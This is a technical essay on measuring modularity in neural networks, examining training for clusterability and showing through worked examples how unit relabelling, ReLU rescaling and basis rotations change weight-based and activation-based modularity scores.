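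A sensible set of gradient-derived groups can also score poorly on a weight-based measure. In the four-unit network, the gradients of the incoming weights can produce the output grouping, but the C of that grouping on those same weights is no better than chance. For the CIFAR-10 network, a low C means that a lot of weight crosses between the groups, but the units in each group may still have learned together. Golechha and colleagues don't report how similar the two partitions were.

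### Training networks to score well

Golechha and colleagues then added C to the training objective, usually with four groups. Starting from gradient-derived groups gave no lasting advantage, so they assigned units to groups arbitrarily, with the first quarter in one group, the next quarter in another, and so on.

C was easy to raise. A small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly while every component trained for modularity reached a C of 1. The language model Pythia-70m reached nearly as high a C after two passes over its fine-tuning data.

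| Groups | 1/k | C before fine-tuning | C after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Lange and colleagues warned that training for a high Q might entrench accidental groups that appear early. Golechha and colleagues deliberately chose arbitrary groups, and C still rose. C can therefore be close to 1 for groups that the task gave no reason to expect.

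Golechha and colleagues then tested whether these groups did different jobs. They switched off every group but one to see whether the remaining group was sufficient for recognising a category, and switched off one group at a time to see whether it was necessary. On CIFAR-10, one group in the modular network was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another was nearly sufficient for ships. Groups in an ordinary network also specialised in categories, so the specialisation can't simply be credited to the new training objective.

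The language models gave weaker results. In Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised by type of question, and the modular version performed worse than the ordinary one. The results for GPT-2 were mixed. In one test, about 30% of samples depended on all four groups in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular one. In another, which left a single group active in one layer, the modular model got 80% of samples wrong, considerably more than the ordinary model.

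Training for a high C did make a network's circuits smaller, and so easier to study. Golechha and colleagues pruned away every connection that a CIFAR-10 network didn't need for a given category. On average, the remaining circuits were 61% larger in ordinary networks than in modular ones. By their count, the connections between groups made up only about 0.4% of the network's parameters, so deleting those connections alone can't explain the difference. But these experiments don't support treating a high C as evidence that each group has its own sub-task. Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for sub-tasks at the wrong level of detail, so their tests could have missed some kind of specialisation.

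### Tasks with separable parts

MNIST may be a poor task for finding agreement between measures. Lange and colleagues say it isn't obvious that the task has a meaningful modular solution, and they think upstream and downstream groups could line up better in larger networks and on more structured tasks. The four-unit network suggests why structure might matter. If we change its outputs to y1 = h1 + h2 and y2 = h3 + h4, each output depends on a single input. Both families of measures then find {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, with an adjusted Rand index of 1 and a transfer score of 0.5. The groupings crossed in the original network because each output needed both inputs. Recognising a digit similarly needs pixels from all over the image, so there is little reason to expect groups based on inputs to match groups based on outputs.

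Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, studied a recurrent network that had to remember two independent bits. Each bit had its own output and its own pair of input channels, one to switch it on and one to switch it off. They divided the recurrent units into two halves in advance, and in some runs they added a penalty on the mutual information between the halves.

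The 20 networks trained with the penalty and the 20 trained without it all learned the task, but only those trained with it were modular as measured by their correlations.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Q from correlations, for the preset halves | −0.016 | 0.299 |
| Separation of the halves by correlation with the outputs | 0.072 | 0.623 |

In the second row, 0 means that both halves correlate equally with the two outputs and 1 means that each half correlates with only one. The negative Q doesn't by itself rule out modules in the networks without the penalty, since their modules might not match the halves chosen beforehand. However, plots of individual units show that most responded to both bits, so a task with separable parts was not enough to produce separate modules.

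Tomoda and colleagues found that, with the penalty, each half received stronger weights from the inputs for one bit and sent stronger weights to the output for the same bit. The upstream and downstream views matched, as they do in the rewired four-unit network. This shows that the two views can match in a trained network, but it is weaker evidence that they would match without the penalty, which pushed the halves apart.

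Tomoda and colleagues also computed Q from the recurrent weights of the same networks. Across their two tasks (the other was to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals), they describe modularity as clear in the correlations and moderate in the weights. The correlations became modular earlier in training, so a researcher comparing the two scores partway through could find modules in a network's activity but not yet in its weights.

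## Checking the scores against relabelling and rescaling

A single modularity measure can give different scores to two networks that behave identically. This happens when a function-preserving change, which alters the weights but leaves the output the same for every input, changes the score. Part of the score then depends on which of several equivalent sets of weights the network uses. ReLU layers allow two such changes, reordering the units and rescaling them. The figures below for the four-unit network and other small examples are hand calculations from the definitions, not published results.

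### Why the output stays the same

Suppose unit j has incoming weights w_j, bias b_j and outgoing weights a_j. The next layer receives the sum of a_j ReLU(w_j · x + b_j) over all units. For any reordering π of the units and any positive number c,

$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\pi(j)}\cdot x+b_{\pi(j)})=\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

$$\frac{a_j}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w_j\cdot x+c\,b_j)=a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

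The first line holds because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. The second holds because multiplying a total by a positive number c doesn't change its sign, so ReLU returns either zero, as before, or c times its previous output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states both rules in this form, with the bias scaled along with the incoming weights. Each unit can have its own c, so a layer of 256 units has 256 scales that the network's output doesn't determine.

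Units can be reordered without changing the network's function in any layer that applies the same function to each unit separately, and *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that this also holds for the channels of a convolutional network. Whether units can be rescaled depends on the activation function. For tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists only sign flips in place of rescaling. A sign flip doesn't change absolute weights, so a tanh network's graph of absolute weights doesn't have the rescaling problem.

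Units that use GELU, a smooth activation function common in language models, can't be rescaled exactly. But many recent models, including Llama-3.1-8B, multiply the activation function's output by a second number that is a linear function of the input. These units can be rescaled exactly, because scaling up the weights that produce the second number and scaling down the unit's outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged.

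Batch normalisation allows another kind of rescaling. If all of a channel's incoming weights double, so does the standard deviation that batch normalisation divides by, and the channel's normalised output stays the same. Filan and colleagues' adjustment for batch normalisation cancels this doubling. It doesn't cancel the rescaling in the second equation, because a researcher can still double the learned factor γ and the learned shift and halve the channel's outgoing weights.

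### Relabelling

Relabelling can't change a graph's highest possible Q or lowest possible n-cut. Neither formula refers to a unit's position in its layer, so every partition of the original network has a counterpart in the reordered one with the same score. Relabelling could, however, change which groups a search returns. If the software breaks the tie in the four-unit network by position, reordering the units could switch its answer from the input grouping to the output grouping.

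Relabelling changes the scores if the groups are fixed by position. In the matrices below, each row is a unit in one layer and each column is a unit in the next. The first two units of each layer form one group and the last two form the other.

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first matrix no weight crosses between groups, so C, the share of squared weight inside groups, is 1. The second matrix describes the same network with the second and third units of the next layer swapped. Half of the weight now crosses between groups, so C is 0.5. Moving the last two columns of the first matrix to the front gives a C of 0. Of the 24 possible column orders, 4 give 1, 16 give 0.5 and 4 give 0, so the average is 0.5. A perfectly modular network with its units in random order should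 therefore score about as well as a network with no modules.

Golechha and colleagues group adjacent units when they train for a high C, and say that this involves no loss of generality. That is right for a network trained from scratch, because the starting weights are random and no unit has a role yet. It is less clear for a language model that already works, because its units have roles. Arbitrary groups will probably split any modules it has, so fine-tuning may have to move functions from one unit to another.

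Other methods make position matter on purpose. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that ordinary networks are less modular than brains because neither the loss nor the usual penalties depend on where a unit sits. In a brain, long connections cost energy and space. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, places the units of each layer along a line and adds a wiring cost to the loss,

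$$\ell_w=\sum_{\text{connections}} d\,|w|,$$

where d is the distance between the two units that a connection joins.

This cost depends on the order of the units. Suppose the hidden units of the four-unit network occupy positions 1 to 4, x1 and y1 sit at 1.5, and x2 and y2 sit at 3.5. If we count only sideways distance, the order h4, h2, h3, h1 has a cost of 14. Swapping h1 and h4 lowers the cost to 6 without changing the output.

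Liu and colleagues make swaps like this during training because they found that gradient descent alone could get stuck with long connections still in place. A layer of 64 units has about 10^89 possible orders, too many to try, so they rank the units by the total absolute value of their incoming and outgoing weights and consider only the top few. For each of these, they make the swap within its layer that reduces the cost most, if any does. The search is slow, so in the experiments they describe in detail, they run it only once every 200 training steps.

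In one experiment, a network had to compute one output from x2 and x4 and another from x1 and x3. It split into two separate parts, visible in a drawing of its weights, and its loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On a regression task, penalizing the size of the weights without the distances or swaps made a network sparse but not modular.

Swapping units handles relabelling much as a free search over groups does, because the lowest wiring cost over all orders doesn't depend on the starting order. A search that tries only some swaps may miss that minimum. In the four-unit network, the wiring cost doesn't determine which units belong together. The order h1, h2, h3, h4 keeps units with the same input adjacent, while the order h1, h3, h2, h4 keeps units with the same output adjacent, and both cost 6.

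### Rescaling the four-unit network

In the weight graph of the four-unit network, the input grouping and the output grouping tie with an n-cut of 0.5. Now multiply every hidden unit's incoming weight by c and divide its outgoing weight by c. The input grouping cuts only outgoing weights and the output grouping cuts only incoming ones, so

$$\text{n-cut}_{\text{input}}=\frac{1}{1+c^2},\qquad \text{n-cut}_{\text{output}}=\frac{c^2}{1+c^2}.$$

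With c = 10, the input grouping's n-cut falls to about 0.01 and the output grouping's rises to 0.99. With c = 1/10, the two values are swapped. Changing c doesn't affect the network's output, but it lets a researcher report either grouping as two almost perfectly separate modules. Q also depends on c. It is 0.25 for both groupings before rescaling, but at c = 10 it is 0.495 for the input grouping and 0.005 for the output grouping.

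Rescaling only some of the units can improve both groupings at once. If c is 10 for h1 and h4 and 1 for h2 and h3, the input grouping's n-cut is about 0.02 and the output grouping's is about 0.17. The input grouping's n-cut is this low only if y2 is grouped with x1, which made no difference before.

When C is computed for one layer of weights, a factor shared by the whole layer cancels, but factors that differ between units do not, so rescaling can change C. Before rescaling, the output grouping has a C of 0.5 on the incoming weights, no better than chance. Multiplying h1 and h4 by 10 raises it to 0.99.

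Comparing a network with shuffled versions of itself doesn't solve the problem. Rescaling individual units makes the weights in a layer more unequal, and unequal weights can give the shuffled networks very low n-cuts, as probably happened with the digit classifiers trained with an L1 penalty. A network might therefore look more modular than its shuffles at one scale and less modular at another.

Pruning can make the effect permanent. A method that removes the smallest weights in the whole network would keep the incoming weights of a unit with a large c and remove its outgoing ones. If it removed half of the four-unit network's weights at c = 10, no signal would reach the outputs.

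### Choosing a scale

When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have a low n-cut, they expected training to lower it by rescaling weights, because pushing more weights towards zero makes it easier to cut weak edges and keep strong ones. They note that this would not make a network "any more modular in any real sense".

They remedy this by fixing the scale after every training step. For each hidden unit, they multiply the incoming weights and bias by the number that makes the square root of their sum of squares equal to √2, then divide the outgoing weights by the same number. The value √2 preserves the benefits of He initialisation, a common way of choosing starting weights for ReLU networks. They use this step only with their penalty for low clusterability, so their main results describe trained networks at the scale training produced.

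Fixing the scale stops training from lowering the n-cut by rescaling, but the n-cut still depends on which scale is chosen. The table compares several conventions on the four-unit network.

| Convention | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | n-cut, input grouping | n-cut, output grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Incoming times 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
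| Outgoing times 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Incoming length √2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Outgoing length √2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Equal lengths | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Filan and colleagues' convention, which fixes the length of each unit's incoming weights, favours the input grouping. Fixing the outgoing weights at the same length instead favours the output grouping, so the choice of convention determines which grouping scores better. Their experiments also show that training can lower the n-cut in other ways. In unpruned digit classifiers, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but the average for shuffled versions fell further, from 10.04 to 8.14. Fixing the length of a unit's incoming weights doesn't stop training from concentrating that length in a few connections. After pruning, the networks trained with the penalty averaged 5.51, against 6.31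 for their shuffles, and seven of the ten had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles.

Making the incoming and outgoing lengths equal seems the fairest of these conventions, because it treats both sides of a unit alike. It restores the tie in the four-unit network at any starting scale. For a single unit, it also minimises the sum of the squared weights. But whether the lengths are equal depends on how we measure them. A unit with one incoming weight of 2 and four outgoing weights of 1 is balanced if we add up squares and unbalanced if we add up absolute values.

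People who rescale networks to speed up training have the same difficulty. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) explain in *Path-conditioned training* that equi-normalisation picks the scales that minimise a chosen norm of the weights, while other methods balance successive layers. They show that several natural criteria agree on toy examples but not on larger models.

We could also build the graph from quantities that rescaling doesn't change. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) uses the product of the weights along each path through a network. On the path from x1 through h1 to y1, rescaling multiplies the incoming weight by c and divides the outgoing weight by c, so the product is always 1. We could therefore set each connection's strength to the sum of the absolute products of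 all the paths that use it. In the four-unit network, every connection lies on one path and has strength 1, so the graph is always the original ring, with its tie.

Listing every path is impossible for a large network. ResNet-18, an image classifier, has around 10^53 paths, according to Lebeurrier and colleagues. However, Gonon and colleagues can compute the total over all paths in a single pass through the network, and differentiating that total would give the share that comes from paths using each connection. The result would still not depend on the data, so the silent unit h5 would keep all of its edges, because each path through it has a product of 1.

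### The scale that training leaves

Nobody multiplies a network's weights by ten before measuring its modularity, so these examples might seem unrealistic. But training doesn't choose a neutral scale either. Because rescaling a unit leaves the loss unchanged, the derivative of the loss with respect to c must be zero. At c = 1 this gives

$$\sum_{\text{incoming}} w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\sum_{\text{outgoing}} a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

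with the bias counted among the incoming weights. In gradient descent with very small steps, the sum of a unit's squared incoming weights changes at a rate of −2 times the left side, and the sum of its squared outgoing weights at −2 times the right side. The difference between the two sums therefore stays constant throughout training. Zhao and colleagues' survey covers conserved quantities of this kind.

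Any imbalance at the start of training can therefore persist. In a network with two inputs, four hidden units and two outputs, He initialisation gives each hidden unit's incoming weights an average squared length of 2 and its outgoing weights an average squared length of 1. If training kept this difference of 1 and arrived at the four-unit network, c² would be about 1.62. The n-cut would then be 0.38 for the input grouping and 0.62 for the output grouping, even though the task gives no reason to prefer either.

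An L2 penalty gradually moves a network towards equal lengths. This gives some reason to trust weight-based scores more for networks trained with a strong L2 penalty than for networks trained without one, at least with regard to scale.

Scale may matter less in ordinary networks than the extreme examples suggest, since normalising the edges had little effect on the groups that Lange and colleagues found. They tested similarity graphs, though, and the result might differ for weight graphs.

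Scale can matter if the network will be trained further. Lebeurrier and colleagues stress that two networks with the same function but different scales generally learn differently, and that extreme imbalance can ruin training. Scale may therefore help explain how a network will change, but it doesn't help explain how the finished network computes its output.

### The same objection to flatness

Researchers had already had this argument about flatness, another property of trained networks. A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and sharp if it rises quickly. A popular hypothesis is that trained networks do well on new data because their minima are flat.

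*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used rescaling to challenge the usual ways of measuring flatness. For example, a ReLU unit with incoming weight v, outgoing weight u, and an input and target of 1 has loss (uv − 1)² when v is positive. The loss is zero whenever uv = 1, and the largest curvature in any direction there is 2(u² + v²). This curvature is 4 at u = v = 1 but about 200 at u = 10 and v = 0.1, although both settings give the same output for every input.

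Dinh and colleagues proved that the same rescaling can make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large in networks with one hidden layer, provided the curvature isn't zero in every direction to begin with. Another definition of flatness, based on the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, makes every minimum infinitely flat. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that, on synthetic tasks, models can generalise perfectly whether their minima are sharp or flat.

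Dinh and colleagues concluded that flatness needs a better definition, not that it has nothing to do with generalisation. The argument about modularity has a similar limit. If rescaling can produce a low n-cut, that score doesn't show whether the network is modular.

### Which measures survive

Multiplying unit i's activation by c_i and unit j's by c_j multiplies their covariance by c_i c_j. Scaling only h1 by 10 makes the covariance between h1 and h2 ten times that between h3 and h4. The input grouping is still the best, but its Q falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

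Correlation is unaffected, because the covariance and the product of the two standard deviations gain the same factor:

$$\frac{c_i c_j\,S_{ij}}{\sqrt{c_i^2 S_{ii}\;c_j^2 S_{jj}}}=\frac{S_{ij}}{\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}}.$$

Input sensitivity is also multiplied by c_i c_j, while output sensitivity and the Hessian of the loss with respect to activations are divided by it. Normalising cancels the factor in all of them, unless rescaling makes a unit's values so tiny that the small minimum Lange and colleagues put on the denominator takes effect. They said it wasn't clear whether raw magnitudes matter. The function a ReLU network computes doesn't by itself determine those magnitudes, which is a further reason to normalise.

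Rescaling also doesn't change the squared Spearman correlation that Hod and colleagues use, because multiplying all of a unit's values by a positive number keeps their ranks the same.

Rescaling leaves the cosine similarity between units' incoming weights unchanged only in the first hidden layer. Rescaling a unit multiplies all of its incoming weights equally, which doesn't change the cosine. But in later layers, rescaling a unit in the previous layer changes one incoming weight of every unit, which can change the cosine. For example, two units with incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.71. If the first sending unit's activation is multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10 to compensate, the incoming weights become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, 0), and the similarity drops to 0.10.

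At any one training step, rescaling doesn't change the cosine similarity between the gradients of two units in the first hidden layer. But a network that starts from rescaled weights will generally follow a different path through training, so scores based on gradients gathered during training may change.

A weight graph can also be repaired by including the activation and the gradient. Suppose unit j feeds unit i through the weight w_ij, z_i is unit i's total before the ReLU, and m is the output or loss we care about. Rescaling both units gives

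$$\left(\frac{c_i}{c_j}\,w_{ij}\right)\left(c_j\,h_j\right)\left(\frac{1}{c_i}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\right)=w_{ij}\,h_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}.$$

Every factor cancels. The last two terms on the right multiply to the derivative of m with respect to w_ij, so the full product is the weight times its gradient. This agrees with Dinh and colleagues' theorem that scaling weights up scales their gradients down by the same factor.

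The product is also a linear estimate of how much m would fall if the connection were removed. If m is y1 + y2, the product's average is 1.5 on every edge of the four-unit network at every scale, so the input and output groupings tie again. All four edges of h5 get zero, because the unit's activation is zero and no gradient passes back through it. This solves two problems of the weight graph, but the score depends on the data and, like other gradient-based scores, can miss redundant units.

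The table summarises how the scores respond to each change.

| Measure | Relabelling | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Q or n-cut from absolute weights, best groups | Unchanged | Changes |
| C, groups fixed by position | Changes | Changes |
| C, best groups of fixed sizes | Unchanged | Changes |
| Wiring cost, positions fixed | Changes | Changes |
| Cosine similarity of incoming weights | Unchanged | Changes beyond the first hidden layer |
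| Path products | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Covariance | Unchanged | Changes |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Input sensitivity, output sensitivity or Hessian, raw | Unchanged | Changes |
| Input sensitivity, output sensitivity or Hessian, normalised | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Derivatives from one layer to the next | Unchanged | Changes |
| Weight times activation times gradient | Unchanged | Unchanged |

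### When units are copies of each other

For some ReLU networks, relabelling and rescaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. For these networks, a score that neither operation changes depends only on the architecture, the function the network computes and the data. A selection theorem needs such a measure.

But some ReLU networks allow further changes, which Zhao and colleagues call hidden symmetries. They cite a proof that networks with one hidden layer have none, except when two units switch on and off at the same boundary. For deeper networks, they report experiments in which hidden symmetries became less likely as layers got wider and more likely as networks got deeper.

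The four-unit network is an example of the degenerate case, because h1 and h2 are copies, as are h3 and h4. We can therefore share out their outgoing weights differently:

$$y_1=y_2=\tfrac12\,(h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4).$$

Both outputs are the same as before for every input, but every hidden unit now affects both outputs equally. Output sensitivity therefore gives all six pairs of units the same edge weight, so its best Q falls from 0.5 to zero and the output grouping disappears, even after normalising. The correlations between the hidden units don't change, so the input grouping keeps its Q of 0.5. In the weight graph, the input grouping's n-cut stays at 0.5 while the output grouping's rises to 1, so the two groupings no longer tie.

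Exact copies are probably rare in trained networks, but dropout produces near-copies. Shifting outgoing weight between two near-copies would change the network's output only slightly but could change its downstream groups a lot.

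## Choosing the basis in which units are defined

Relabelling and rescaling change a unit's position or scale, but each unit still responds to the same thing. In some parts of a network, we can also replace the units with mixtures of them. A layer's n activations are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and a basis is the set of directions along which we measure those coordinates. The individual units are one basis, and rotating the axes gives another. If no nonlinearity acts on the units one by one, the next layer's weights can undo the rotation, so the output stays the same for every input. The figures for the small examples below are again hand calculations.

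### A rotated linear layer

A simple example is a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no ReLU. Each hidden unit copies one input (h1 = x1 and h2 = x2), and each output copies one hidden unit. The weight graph consists of two separate chains, x1–h1–y1 and x2–h2–y2, so its n-cut is 0.

Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and undo the rotation in the next layer:

$$h_1'=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2},\quad h_2'=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_1=\frac{h_1'+h_2'}{\sqrt2},\quad y_2=\frac{h_2'-h_1'}{\sqrt2}.$$

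Substituting the first pair of equations into the second gives y1 = x1 and y2 = x2, as before. But each hidden unit now connects to both inputs and both outputs, and all eight weights have the same size, 0.71. The best two-way n-cut is 1, and no partition has a Q above zero. Smaller rotations also matter. After a rotation by θ degrees, up to 45, the original groups have an n-cut of

$$\frac{2\sin\theta}{\cos\theta+\sin\theta},$$

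which is already 0.30 at 10 degrees.

The similarity measures respond differently.

| | Original | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Best two-way n-cut of the weight graph | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation of the hidden units, equal input variances | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of the hidden units, input variances 4 and 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Input sensitivity between the hidden units | 0 | 0 |
| Output sensitivity between the hidden units | 0 | 0 |

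The inputs are independent throughout. The covariance of the rotated units is half the difference between the two input variances, so it is zero when the variances are equal. With input variances of 4 and 1, the covariance is 1.5 and each rotated unit has a variance of 2.5, so their correlation is 0.6. The normalised output sensitivity stays at zero because the rotated units' derivatives, (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2, are at right angles. This depends on the network treating both inputs alike. If larger weights into y1 made it twice x1, the normalised output sensitivity would also rise from 0 to 0.6.

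A correlation of zero doesn't show that the two computations are in separate units. If each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the original units share no mutual information. The rotated units are uncorrelated but share 1 bit, because one of them is zero exactly when the other is not.

An n-cut of zero stays zero under rotations that only mix units within the same module, but rotations that mix units across modules can create connections between them. A researcher who doesn't yet know the modules can't tell which kind of rotation separates the network from a version in which the modules are easier to see.

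### Where a rotation changes nothing

If W1 and W2 are the weight matrices before and after a linear layer, only their product affects the output, so any invertible matrix M gives an equivalent network:

$$W_2W_1=(W_2M^{-1})(MW_1).$$

Few networks have hidden layers that are linear throughout, but transformers, the architecture of most language models, contain several linear spaces.

Two of them are inside each attention head. To decide how much one position in a text should draw on another, a head computes a query vector for the first position and a key vector for the second, then takes their dot product. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows that rotating both vectors in the same way leaves the dot product unchanged. Many recent models have less freedom here because they encode position by rotating queries and keys, and not every additional rotation is compatible with that step. The head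 then passes a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each position, through an output matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that only the product of the value and output matrices affects the result. In a head with 64 internal dimensions, the value and output weights therefore have 64², or 4,096, degrees of freedom that don't affect what the head computes. A weight graph that used these 64 dimensions as nodes would have a largely arbitrary modularity score.

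The third linear space is the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices, so a rotation can cancel out here too, provided it doesn't change the effect of normalisation. Models such as Llama use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the division has the same effect in any rotated basis. But RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which would make the result depend on the basis. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, therefore absorbs these scales into the adjacent weight matrices before rotating.

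Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The remedy is again to move the subtraction into neighbouring weights. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes it as multiplication by a fixed matrix, which linear layers can absorb. The resulting network uses RMSNorm and computes the same function.

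According to *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share one rotation matrix for the computation to remain exactly the same. This still leaves 294,528 independent angles to choose in the smallest GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

ReLU units don't allow this. If the hidden units in the rotated example had ReLUs, the inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 would give h1' a negative total, which the ReLU would replace with zero. Both outputs would then be 1.5 instead of 1 and 2. When a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, rotating the units generally changes the network's outputs, which may be why L2 regularisation raised Q in Lange and colleagues' digit classifiers.

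There is an exception for ReLU units that switch on and off together. Bushnaq and colleagues call such units synchronised, and show that we can mix them using any invertible matrix without negative entries. All four units of the four-unit network are on in all four cases, so we can replace them with

$$h_1'=h_2'=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2),\qquad h_3'=h_4'=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2),$$

and set y1 = (h1' + h3')/3 and y2 = (h2' + h4')/3. The outputs are the same as before in every case. But h1' and h3' now have a correlation of 0.8, and the input grouping's Q, computed from squared correlations, falls from 0.5 to −0.06. So correlation, which survived rescaling, doesn't survive this change. Strictly, the change preserves the function only where the units are synchronised. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 2, the original y1 is 2 and the new one is 1.

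### Does training prefer the units?

Training can favour one basis even when a rotation would leave the output unchanged. An L1 penalty, for example, favours the original version of the linear network, because the absolute weights sum to 4 before the rotation and 5.66 after it. An L2 penalty favours neither version, because the squared weights sum to 4 in both.

A basis is privileged if something about the architecture or training makes its directions special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why a few coordinates of the residual stream reach extreme values, up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. In a 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 of these extreme coordinates out of 1,280. If the basis were arbitrary, a large feature would normally spread over many coordinates.

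The researchers measured the effect with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's activations had a much higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Replacing LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that treats all directions alike didn't remove the extreme values. Rotating all of the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so the model didn't depend on its original basis.

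Elhage and colleagues then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, so that the layers computed in one basis and passed information along in another. The model performed as well as usual. The extreme values appeared in the basis of the computation but not in the basis of the stream. This points to the training process, particularly to Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately, which makes its updates depend on the axes used to describe the weights. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but did not claim to have proved it. The follow-up post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that small language models trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam had no privileged basis. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains less well after a random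 rotation of the whole parameter space, so its dependence on the axes affects more than the extreme values.

A coordinate can be privileged without being meaningful. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether different language models arrive at similar coordinates in their residual streams. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on sentences they had not used for matching. Across 12 pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 in the original basis and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the correlation was higher in the original basis for every pair. The original coordinates also matched human brain recordings and linguistic features better than the rotated ones did.

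However, the best rotation the researchers could find matched other models and linguistic features much better than the original basis did. The original basis's advantage over random rotations was close to zero before training and grew during training. So the coordinates of the residual stream aren't arbitrary, but they are a poor choice of node for a weight graph. Single units are easier to justify as nodes inside the feedforward layers, where, as de Varda and colleagues note, the nonlinearity privileges them by construction.

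In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell and colleagues worked out when training should give each variable its own units. Their theory covers linear networks that reproduce their inputs using nonnegative activations, with a penalty on large activations and weights. Requiring nonnegative activations breaks the symmetry between a basis and its rotations, even in a linear network.

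For example, suppose two sources, s1 and s2, each range from −1 to 1 with an average of 0. A unit that carries one source needs a constant offset of 1 to stay nonnegative, and the two offsets add 1² + 1² = 2 to the average squared activation. Two units rotated by 45 degrees would carry (s1 + s2)/√2 and (s1 − s2)/√2. If every combination of the sources occurs, these mixed units need offsets of √2, which add 4, so keeping the sources separate gives a lower penalty. If the sources never reach their extremes together, so that |s1| + |s2| is at most 1, the mixed units need offsets of only 1/√2, which add 1, so mixing gives a lower penalty. The rest of the penalty is the same in both bases.

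The sources can be uncorrelated in both situations. The outcome depends on which combinations of source values occur, which is why the title refers to range instead of independence. A researcher who knows the sources and their ranges could therefore judge in advance whether single units are likely to be a good basis for a ReLU network, whose activations also can't be negative.

### Too much freedom

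If the units may be the wrong basis, it is tempting to search for the basis that makes the network look most modular. This fails for a simple reason. Singular value decomposition writes any weight matrix as

$$W=USV^{\mathsf T},$$

where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and S has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. If we measure the inputs in the basis given by V and the outputs in the basis given by U, each input direction affects only one output direction.

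For example, the outputs y1 = 2x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 + 2x2 have a best two-way n-cut of 0.67. In terms of sums and differences, the same layer is

$$\frac{y_1+y_2}{\sqrt2}=3\,\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \frac{y_1-y_2}{\sqrt2}=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2},$$

and its n-cut is 0. A matrix of 64 × 64 random numbers would likewise turn into 64 separate pairs. Comparing the trained weights with shuffled ones would at least reveal the problem, since the shuffled weights would also have an n-cut of 0.

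An obvious constraint is to give each layer a single basis, which has to suit both its incoming and its outgoing weights. In general, no rotation of a hidden layer makes both weight matrices diagonal. But the constraint doesn't prevent diagonalization if a basis may stretch the space as well as rotate it. Bushnaq and colleagues show how to choose one basis per layer so that every layer of a deep linear network becomes diagonal. Their method amounts to multiplying all the weight matrices together and decomposing the product.

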